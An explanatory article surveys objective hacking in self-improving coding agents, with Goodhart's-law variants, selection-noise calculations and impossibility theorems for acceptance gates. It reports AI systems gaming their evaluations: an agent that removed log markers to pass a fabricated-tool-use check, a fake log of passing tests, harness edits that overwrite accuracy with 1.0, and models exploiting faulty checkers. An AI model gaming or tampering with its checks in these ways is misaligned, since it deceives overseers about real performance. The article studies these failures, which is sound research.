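# Objective hacking in self-improving AI agents, and evaluation with several signals as a remedy

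## How an agent improves itself by keeping the versions that score best

A self-improving agent is an AI agent that changes its own code, prompts, tools or stored notes and then continues from the changed version. It consists of a language model, which produces text, and a harness, the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn this text into actions such as editing a file or running a program. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, group self-improving agents by which part changes. Retraining the model is slow and expensive, while editing the harness is quick, and the edits are easy to undo. The best-known self-improving coding agents change only the harness.

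The agent improves through a loop in which the system proposes a change, runs the changed agent on a set of tasks, scores the results, and keeps or discards the change. The newly proposed version is the candidate, and the accepted version it would replace is the incumbent.

The simplest form of the loop changes only the prompt, the written instructions that a model receives with each task. Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer complaints by department. A second model receives the current instructions and their score on two hundred complaints that staff have already sorted, then writes several new wordings. The system runs each wording on the same complaints, counts the correct answers, keeps the best-scoring wording and starts another round from it. Ren and colleagues classify such methods as "scalar-feedback optimization". Nobody has to understand why one wording beats another,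 because the system chooses by score alone.

### Why measurement replaced proof

The Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, has a much stricter standard for accepting changes. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change will raise its expected total future reward. The proof must account for every self-modification that might follow.

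Nobody can supply such proofs for a working AI agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests. The effect of even this seemingly helpful tool depends on how the coding agent's underlying model was trained and on the tasks, and a tool tuned to one setup may confuse the agent in another. The paper's system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), therefore tests each change on a coding benchmark and records the result. A proof would hold in every situation its axioms describe, whereas a benchmark score is direct evidence only about the benchmark's tasks and indirect evidence about anything else.

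### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

The DGM starts from one coding agent with two tools, a command line and an editor that can only overwrite whole files. Each of its 80 rounds produces one new agent. Zhang and colleagues ran it on SWE-bench, where an agent must fix real reported problems in Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages.

A round begins with the choice of a parent. Earlier working versions sit in an archive, and the system draws from it at random, with odds that rise with an agent's score and fall with the number of working children it already has. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the weight is

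w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is w divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth gets about 0.05. Once the stronger agent has nine working children its weight has also dropped to 0.05, and a childless weak agent is about as likely to be the next parent.

The next step is to diagnose the parent's failures. In outline, the parent reads its own evaluation logs, but in the experiments Zhang and colleagues gave that job to a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which they found better at reasoning. On SWE-bench, o1 receives the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the patch the parent produced, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It must propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, phrased like a feature request to a software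 engineer. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), an analysis of the released logs, adds that on Polyglot each diagnosis starts from a single task, drawn at random from those the parent failed. The parent has no access to the private tests while it works on a task, but o1 does when it plans the parent's next edit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for hard-coded answers, and report that they found none when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand.

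The parent then carries out the request by editing its own code, as it would for any other programming task. On SWE-bench, some of these edits let the agent view a file by line range, replace an exact string instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task, then use another model call to pick the best.

The child is tested in stages because running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. The first 10 tasks mainly show whether the child can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a child that solves over 40% of the first 10 tasks gets 50 more, and there is no 200-task stage.

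The system adds a child to the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. It discards the rest, which came to about half on SWE-bench. This requirement is an acceptance gate, a condition that a high score elsewhere cannot make up for. The system uses the score later to set an agent's odds of becoming a parent, and the experimenters use it to pick the best agent at the end. Keeping weaker versions helped. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. The system reached 39.7% on SWE-bench when Zhang and colleagues made it always build on the current top scorer, and 23.0% when they made it always build on the latest working version.

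The full DGM raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the entire Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% of tasks and the best evolved agent solved 30.7%. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and one SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later, higher results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task SWE-bench subset and 93.3% on Polyglot, but these used different models, so better loops alone cannot explain the difference.

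Much of the SWE-bench gain looks like real skill. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The same evolved agent also scored twice as high as the starting agent on Polyglot, which was not used during its evolution. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8% and its starting agent scored 35.6%, so most of its edits seem to have helped only with o3-mini.

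### What later systems let the agent edit

In the DGM, the agent could rewrite its tools and workflow, but not the diagnosis step or the rule for choosing parents, which the researchers wrote. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the DGM and makes the diagnosis step editable too. It combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites agents, into one program. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including its prompts, output parsing, tools, memory, logging, error handling, control flow and number of model calls. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds, partly to prevent gaming of the evaluation. The rule for choosing parents is also fixed, except in one side experiment, where the agents' own rules did no better than the hand-written one.

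On Polyglot the new system's gains were similar to the DGM's. Outside coding, its accuracy in predicting whether conferences had accepted unseen research papers rose from zero to 71%, against 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The rise from zero overstates the improvement, because the starting agent failed only by answering in the wrong format. Stronger evidence came from a transfer test, in which Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce graders of olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds the best graders scored 0.63, while those from the original meta agent scored zero, which shows that the system had got better at improving agents as well as at the tasks it had practised.

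Other successors changed the evidence used to choose an edit or the rule for keeping it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticises edits based on one agent's failure at one task, and lets an agent also learn from its attempts at several tasks or from another lineage's attempt at the same task. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system that improves an agent for machine-learning research. AIDE² is stricter than the DGM about which versions it builds on. A candidate replaces the incumbent only if it earns a higher grade on data that the agent being revised never sees. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

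### The score and the goal

Every loop of this kind selects versions by a proxy, a measured quantity that only approximates what the designers want (the true objective). In the DGM, the proxy is the share of benchmark tasks solved, and the true objective is an agent that is good at programming and at improving itself further.

Even without cheating, an agent's benchmark score can be a weak predictor of how well its descendants will do. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured this relationship in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. The score-based guidance in the DGM and a similar system, SICA, correlated with the descendants' success at only 0.27 to 0.44. An estimate that pooled the test results of an agent and all its descendants reached 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other.

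A test is visible if the agent can read it or get scores from it while it improves, and hidden if the agent never sees it. This applies to the whole improvement loop, not just a single attempt at a task, so the "private" SWE-bench tests were visible in the DGM because their contents reached the model that planned the edits. AIDE² falls in between because the agent being revised never sees the hidden grade, but the agent that rewrites it reads the grades of all earlier versions. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the results on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in selection. *Hyperagents* separates the data more cleanly in paper review, using one set of papers for feedback, a second for choosing parents and a third only for the final evaluation.

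### Objective hacking and its neighbours

Zhang and colleagues introduced the term objective hacking for something they saw in the DGM: "optimizing for the measurable objective instead of truly solving the underlying problem". In their example, an agent got a perfect score on a check for invented tool use by removing the markers the check relied on. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In a loop that selects on a proxy, objective hacking means raising the proxy without achieving the true objective. Intent is not part of the definition, and a version that scores well for a bad reason is just as likely to be kept whether or not anything in the model resembled a plan to cheat.

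Reward hacking is a broader term than objective hacking. It covers any system trained or directed by a reward or score, including an agent that cheats once on one task and leaves no descendants. Definitions differ in how much harm they require. *SpecBench* (2026), in its abstract on self-improving code agents, counts any gain on an easily computed proxy that doesn't improve the true objective. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) restates a narrower, formal definition by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, under which a proxy is unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A version that scores higher while its real performance stays flat meets the first definition but would not, by itself, show that the proxy is hackable under the second. Objective hacking includes both this case and cases where real performance falls.

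*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) defines harness tampering as harness changes that corrupt how the system runs, scores, selects or records versions, or what it passes on to later ones. In the paper's opening example, two lines in a mostly harmless edit replace the agent's real accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before it is saved to disk. Tampering like this is one way to hack the objective, but an agent can also game a score without tampering with the harness, for instance by hard-coding the answers to visible tests. Some tampering, such as reading files without authorization, may not raise the score at all.

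Overfitting can occur even when the scoring has no flaw. When a loop tries dozens of versions on the same few tasks, the winner scores highest partly because it happens to suit those tasks or got lucky on them. On Polyglot, the DGM gained 24 percentage points on the 50-task subset that guided the search and 16.5 on the full benchmark, a gap that ordinary overfitting could explain. Testing on new tasks exposes overfitting but may not expose objective hacking, because a version that exploits a weakness in the scorer keeps its high score on new tasks as long as the weakness remains.

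An honest error is a change that fails to do what it was meant to do, such as a new tool with a bug. Most errors lower the score or break the agent, so selection tends to remove them. Errors are sometimes hard to distinguish from objective hacking. Sakana AI's own account of its project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of passing unit tests it had never run, and later took the log as evidence that its code worked. Sakana AI presents this as reward hacking. But on SWE-bench the score came from the benchmark's own tests, so the fake log could not have raised the agent's score there, and it looks more like an error that misled the agent.

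### Four signals besides a single score

A verification signal is the result of checking work against a stated condition, using a test, a proof checker or an LLM judge (a language model that grades an agent's work). An outcome signal is the result in the task environment or in actual use, on cases the agent does not control. A cost signal is the time, money or tokens (the text fragments that models process) that an agent uses on a task. A repetition signal shows either whether a result recurs when someone repeats the run, or whether the agent keeps repeating actions without progress.

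AIDE² already uses cost and repeated runs in simple ways. It gives every version the same dollar budget for a given task, so a version cannot get a higher grade by spending more. It also runs each task several times and averages the scores, so one lucky run counts for less.

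## Why selecting on a proxy leads away from the goal

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a central bank may notice that the money supply and inflation rise together. Once it starts steering the money supply, banks and borrowers change their habits and the link weakens.

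Both versions describe what happens but not why. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four causes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart discussed. The distinctions matter for self-improving agents because a remedy for one cause may not address another.

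### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting on a proxy selects for both the goal and the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so a very high score usually reflects both a high goal value and a lot of noise in its favor. If a loop tests twenty equally good rewrites of a prompt, one still scores highest because its wording happens to suit the test tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

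Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values far outside the range in which people observed its link to the goal. Suppose early versions of a coding agent read two to ten files before editing, and those that read more write better fixes, so the designers score versions by the number of files they read. After many rounds, the winners read 300 files, which crowd the bug report out of the model's context window, and the fixes get worse. The link can fail because it was only a simplified fit to the ordinary range, or because the underlying process changes past some threshold.

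Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Suppose agents whose logs end with the line "all tests passed" have usually solved the task, so the designers add points for that line. A successful test run produces the line, but an edit that prints it after every task raises the score without improving the code. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not improve their learning.

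Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from those of the people who chose the proxy. A common form is the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras unexpectedly led people to breed them for the money. In a self-improvement loop, the model that writes the edits might have learned in training to value passing checks. It could then read the scoring script, find that a crashed test counts as a pass, and write an edit that crashes the tests.

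Selection would keep an edit that exploits a weakness in the scorer even if the edit arose by accident, so the causal and adversarial variants differ mainly in how likely such an edit is to appear. A model that looks for these weaknesses will find them sooner than random variation would. New test tasks, the usual check for overfitting, help only with the regressional variant.

### How much of a high score is luck

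The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Write an agent's score as S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is an independent error with mean zero. Suppose that both are normally distributed, that quality has mean μ and variance τ² across agents, and that the error has variance σ². The covariance of Q and S is then τ², because the error is unrelated to quality, and the variance of S is τ² + σ². Let

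k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The quantity Q − kS has zero covariance with S. For jointly normal variables this makes it independent of S, so its expected value is (1 − k)μ whatever the score. Adding kS back gives

E[Q | S] = μ + k(S − μ).

On average, an agent's true lead over the mean is a fraction k of its measured lead. Suppose true success rates vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each agent attempts 50 tasks. The standard error of a score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 points, which makes k about 0.34. An agent that scores 54% has an expected true rate of about 45%, so luck accounts for roughly two thirds of its measured lead.

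If 80 agents, as many as the DGM produced in one run, all have a true success rate of exactly 40% and each attempts 50 tasks, their scores will have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will score about 40 + 2.4 × 7, or 57%. The extra 17 points are entirely luck, and the agent's expected score on 50 new tasks is 40%. With 200 tasks per agent, the standard error halves and the best score would be about 48%.

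Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls this downside of selection an "overfitting tax" and notes that in an evolutionary loop it depends on all the candidates evaluated. Spreading 80 candidates over many generations does not necessarily reduce it.

The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. In a real loop, the candidates are edits of the same agent and face the same tasks, so they share some of the noise in their scores, and shared noise does not help one candidate beat another. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops in which small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, and found that roughly half of the noise in a candidate's measured gain was specific to that candidate. The top score among 80 real candidates would therefore overstate that candidate's quality by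 less than 17 points.

The overstatement was still large. In each round, the model wrote four new instructions, and the system kept the best if it beat the current one on a fixed set of items. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items that the loop never used. In a study whose hypotheses they fixed in advance, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the unseen items when the loop selected on 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it selected on 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the score in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on unseen items fell by 0.6 points.

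Most proposals in these loops were harmful, which makes the bias worse. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new instructions improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. Suppose a candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by e, and the comparison noise has a standard deviation of e. The system accepts the candidate only when the noise exceeds e, and in those cases the noise averages 1.53e. Such candidates are therefore logged with an average gain of about 0.5e, even though each one is worse than the incumbent by e.

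Hu and Tang prove that, in their model, if every proposal is slightly harmful and the system draws new test items each round, the agent gets steadily worse while each accepted change appears in the log as a success. Their pre-registered loops, which reused the same items, did not show this steady decline. One possible reason is that when items are reused, a current version that scored well by luck keeps its score, so later candidates have to beat an inflated number and the loop accepts fewer of them. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not isolate it from other possible causes.

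*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. For normal variables, this is the formula above. The correction improves the estimate of how good the winner is, but it often doesn't change which candidate wins. If every candidate faces the same number of tasks, the correction shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which preserves their order.

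When candidates face different numbers of tasks, as they do in the DGM, the one with the higher score can have the lower expected true success rate. With the same spread of true quality as before, an agent that scores 60% on 10 tasks has an expected rate of about 42%, while one that scores 52% on 200 tasks has an expected rate of about 48%.

Hu and Tang tested a Bayesian acceptance rule in complete runs, using prior estimates from pilot experiments. With 16 items, it ended about 2 points below the simple rule of keeping whatever scores better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using more selection items helped on a question-sorting task, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, but brought no clear benefit on school mathematics problems. Repeating runs can also reduce the noise.

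An agent with an inflated score can still be good. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) removed the separate selection set from its system, so that the loop chose versions on the same tasks it learned from. The resulting agent scored 100% on those tasks but 66.7% on the test, close to the 67.3% reached with a separate selection set. *RoboPhD* (2026) deliberately accepts noisy selection. It scores agents on only 20 examples per round, too few to distinguish agents of similar quality, and uses the evaluations it saves to run more rounds of evolution, on the assumption that producing better agents matters more than knowing which one is best.

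### When more selection makes the agent worse

If the errors in a score are normally distributed, choosing the top scorer from a larger pool of agents still helps. The top scorer of a thousand agents has a more inflated score than the top scorer of ten, but its expected quality is also higher, as long as the agents differ in quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this depends on how often very large errors occur. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which extreme optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the errors are long-tailed.

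Testing more candidates can produce a worse winner if the scorer has a rare bug. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand triggers the bug and gets a perfect score, although it solves only 10% of tasks. All the others solve 40%, and the scorer grades them correctly. The chance that the bug decides the winner is 1% with 10 candidates, 8% with 80, and 63% with 1,000. Each extra candidate costs money and lowers the winner's expected true success rate, which falls from nearly 40% with 10 candidates to about 21% with 1,000.

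A real loop probably has both kinds of error, with sampling noise in every score and an occasional flaw in the scorer that some edit exposes. A small trial can therefore make a scorer look more reliable than it is, because a bug that none of the first fifty candidates triggered may determine which of the next thousand is selected.

### What an evaluation leaves out

A score with no noise and no bugs can still mislead if it covers only part of what the designers want. A coding benchmark may check whether the tests pass but not whether another programmer could read the code. Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that an agent optimised under such an evaluation will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation doesn't measure.

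Their main theorem rests on four axioms:

- Quality has at least two dimensions, such as correctness and readability.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.

A fifth axiom, about tools, enters only in a later theorem.

In the model, the designers give each dimension i a weight w_i, and the evaluation attaches a reward r_i to each dimension it measures. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. It behaves as if a measured dimension had the weight λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i and an unmeasured one had only (1 − λ)w_i. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than the designers' priorities, which the agent may have partly absorbed.

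The proof compares these weights with the designers' weights. An unmeasured dimension keeps a fraction 1 − λ of the weight the designers give it, and every measured dimension keeps a larger fraction. Suppose an unmeasured dimension received more effort than in the ideal division. The conditions for an optimum would then require every other dimension to receive more effort too, and the total would exceed the budget. So the unmeasured dimension receives less, at least when both divisions give every dimension some effort.

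A small example shows what the theorem predicts when the designers add a measure. Suppose the designers give passing tests, readability and security a weight of 1 each. Let quality be the square root of effort, λ be one half and the budget be 100 units. The best division of the budget then gives each dimension effort in proportion to the square of its weight.

| What the evaluation rewards | Effort on tests | Effort on readability | Effort on security | Value to the designers |
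|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal division | 33 | 33 | 33 | 17.3 |
| Tests only, reward 1 | 67 | 17 | 17 | 16.3 |
| Tests and readability, reward 1 each | 44 | 44 | 11 | 16.7 |
| Tests, reward 1; readability, reward 3 | 19 | 76 | 5 | 15.3 |

Measuring readability raises the total value, but it also draws effort away from security, the one dimension still unmeasured. If readability is rewarded too heavily, the designers end up worse off than when they measured tests alone. In this model, an additional signal helps only if its weight is about right, and it makes the remaining gaps in measurement more dangerous.

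The argument comes from the economics of employment. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models workers who divide their effort among several tasks, some of them hard to measure. A bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the others. This helps explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentive pay. The counterpart in a self-improvement loop would be to select less strictly on the score, which corresponds to a lower λ.

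Wang and Huang credit the main result to this older work. They add that designers can often inspect an AI evaluator in a way that employers cannot inspect their own incentive schemes. They define a distortion index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designers' weight, which designers could estimate before deployment. In the last row of the table, the index is 2 for readability, 1 for tests and 0.5 for security.

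The theorem depends on the assumption that effort spent on one dimension is lost to the others. Real loops partly meet this assumption. A limit on tokens or time fixes the budget for each task, but a better file editor can help with tests, readability and security at once. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the effect. They also compare the agent's division of effort with the ideal division of the same budget, so an agent can improve on every dimension from one version to the next without contradicting the theorem.

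The proof also assumes that some dimensions earn no reward. It does not depend on how many numbers the evaluation returns. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score measures only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator, but a single score that added up all the dimensions with the designers' weights would lead the agent to the ideal division. Nobody has such a score for programming, so the conclusion still applies to real benchmarks.

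The later theorem concerns agents with many tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that a fixed share α of tool pairs each add one more, because one tool's output may be the wrong input for the other. With T tools there are then at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions. If α is 0.2, this minimum is 19 for ten tools and 58 for twenty. If an evaluation covers 10 dimensions for ten tools and 20 for twenty, the share it covers still falls from about half to about a third.

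This is relevant to self-improving agents that write themselves new tools while the benchmark stays the same. The fall in coverage follows from the axiom, although it is unclear whether the share of interacting pairs stays constant as tools accumulate. Wang and Huang also conclude that the harm grows as coverage falls, but their support for this is weaker. Their main theorem does not establish it, and in the table the designers lose value when an overweighted measure increases coverage. They propose giving the same model more tools to see whether its unmeasured qualities decline. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

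### Whether any procedure can judge improvement

Better coverage and more test tasks would bring the proxy closer to the goal. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic procedure could close the gap completely. They call this procedure a gate. It receives the incumbent and a candidate, and must always finish by accepting or rejecting the candidate. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

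Their first theorem is that no gate can be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting every improvement) for all programs, even with a very simple definition of quality. A program scores 1 if it stops on the input 0 and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. If a perfect gate existed, one could write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. With an incumbent that scores 0, the gate would either accept a program that is no better or reject a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

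The second theorem shows that a search procedure also can't be guaranteed to find even one good candidate, though this might seem easier than judging them all. This holds even if the procedure can read the code of the program that generates the candidates. The generator can offer one candidate that fails if the search picks it and succeeds otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the incumbent. If the search picks the special candidate, it gets a failure. If it picks a copy, it gains nothing, and if it picks nothing, it misses an improvement.

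Randomness does not make a perfect gate possible. If a gate that flips coins always finishes and errs with probability at most one third, an ordinary program could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorems rule out. Keeping the gate's code secret stops an attacker from building a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists. The theorems apply only to procedures that a computer can carry out in full, so they do not cover a human reviewer.

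Much of this mathematics is old. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the first theorem is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. Their contribution is to apply it to self-improvement, extend it to search and show which restrictions bring the guarantees back. They checked the three main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

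Each guarantee is easy to obtain alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Requiring proof also makes the Gödel machine sound, but it causes the machine to miss infinitely many real improvements.

The impossibility result assumes that programs may run for any length of time and that the gate must be right about every possible program. Real loops do not meet the first assumption, because they stop each test after a set time. Moser and colleagues prove that if the number of candidates is finite and each has a time limit, the system can find an improvement whenever there is one by running them all. The self-referring candidate no longer works as a counterexample, because running the gate takes longer than any candidate's time limit. A candidate that tried to run it would time out and score 0.

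This guarantee covers only the time-limited score. The designers' true objective usually includes behaviour that no fixed-length test can cover, so the impossibility result still applies to it. The theorems are about worst cases, however. They show that every automatic gate makes some mistake, but not whether a real agent would ever propose a program that triggers it.

### How a series of accepted updates can do harm

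A score measured under a time limit can rise in every round while true performance falls. Moser and colleagues prove this with an example that needs no self-reference or adversary. Suppose there are ten tasks and the first agent solves all of them, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After one update, the agent solves one task quickly and eight slowly, so its measured score is 1 and its true score is 9. After five updates, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. The gate accepts every update because each one raises the measured score, which is the only score it has.

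This result depends on the time limit, and most real loops have one. The proof shows only that such a series of updates can exist. An edit that speeds up one task without breaking another would earn the same measured score as a harmful edit, so the gate does not select for harmful edits. The damage is also limited, because every task solved within the time limit is truly solved, so the true score can never fall below the measured score. This bound does not hold for flawed tests, because they can pass incorrect work. An occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the lost tasks, but it is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of those tests.

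Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, offers a rough model of the speed at which a proxy loses its value. It describes an agent by a set of adjustable numbers, like the weights of a neural network. The ideal update would move these numbers in the direction g that raises the true score fastest. The actual update moves them by ρg plus noise, where ρ measures how well the agent's internal score agrees with the true one. Some of the noise, with variance σ_G², comes from the agent's own varied attempts, and some, with variance σ_V², comes from errors in checking them. For a step of size η, the model guarantees an expected improvement if

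ρ > (ηL / 2) × (ρ² + (σ_G² + σ_V²) / |g|²),

where L limits how sharply the true score can curve. Agreement with the true score has to outweigh the harm that noise does on a curved surface, and larger steps increase that harm.

Chojecki then assumes that ρ falls as the agent optimises its internal score, at a rate γ times the speed at which the agent changes. When ρ is small, the guarantee fails at about

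ρ_crit = ηL(σ_G² + σ_V²) / (2|g|²).

Suppose ηL is 0.1 and the total noise variance is four times |g|², so the threshold is 0.2. If ρ starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.05 for each unit of change, the guarantee lasts for 12 units. Halving the noise variance lowers the threshold to 0.1 but extends the guarantee only to 14 units. In this model, making the evaluator more precise helps little if its agreement with the goal keeps declining, so Chojecki recommends renewing the evaluator periodically with new human data, stronger teachers or richer checks.

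The result depends on the assumption that ρ declines, which Chojecki calls heuristic. The guarantee is also one-sided, so an agent below the threshold may still improve. The derivation leaves out systematic bias in the evaluator, although a scorer that consistently rewards the wrong thing is the main concern in objective hacking. Finally, the model describes small, smooth changes to numbers, whereas a harness edit changes code abruptly. One bad line can reduce the agreement between score and goal from high to zero in one round.

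## Format checks, judges' scores and confidence as targets

Checking whether an agent has solved a task can be slow or expensive, so many self-improvement loops score something easier to observe, such as the format of the agent's log, an LLM judge's opinion, or the agent's confidence. None of these shows that the work is correct, although good agents tend to score well on them at first.

### Format and log checks

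The DGM's best-known case of objective hacking comes from a side experiment on fabricated tool use. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text without calling the tool.

Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM the task of stopping the model from inventing tool calls. The harness wrote special markers into the log with every real call. When the model imitated an earlier call, it tended to copy the markers, so markers in its own text were a sign of an invented call.

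Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, since an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. On each task, the agent earned up to 1 point for a log without invented tool calls. Only an agent that passed this check could earn up to 1 more point for using tools in every call to the model. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

The experiment ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result, and Zhang and colleagues found no hacking in it. Its ancestors first improved the logging, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the output when no tool had run. The model still writes fake tool calls, but deleting them should stop the agent from later treating a fake result as evidence.

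Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. Although the instructions prohibited changing the markers, the second modification replaced them with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check found none, whether or not it invented tool calls. This is causal Goodhart because the edit directly produced marker-free text, which had been a result of honest tool use.

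The edit looks like routine tidying, and a reviewer who did not know how the check worked might well have approved it. The agents could not read the checking functions while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues say hacking was more frequent when the agents could read them, but give no rates. Hiding the functions was not enough to prevent hacking, because the agent's own code still wrote the log the check read.

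Format rules cause similar trouble when researchers train models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty scoring in reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights so that rewarded outputs become more likely. Programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. Some of a model's early gain under such a checker may therefore come from learning the notation the checker accepts. One model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

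Wrongly accepted answers do more damage. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks, researchers planted a fault that made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python". After training, the model answered 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. With a similar fault that accepted answers beginning with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. A third fault worked only half the time, and the model did not learn to exploit it.

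The loss depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward it brought. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it. Reinforcement learning can only reward a trigger that the model happens to produce, but a model that edits a harness may search for one.

### Judges' scores

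Designers use an LLM judge when no program can check the work, such as a contract review or the readability of code. The judge's scores track quality at first because clear explanations and tidy code usually come from agents that did the work well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong over several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

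The paper reports eleven kinds of failure, although its catalogue has twelve entries. The failures come from one team's work with one family of models, mostly on sets of fewer than 20 cases and with a single run for each result. The results show that such failures occur in practice, but not how common they are.

One loop tuned the instructions for a judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5, keeping those that brought its ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the program that read its answers silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop accepted the rewrite, and a human audit later caught the problem.

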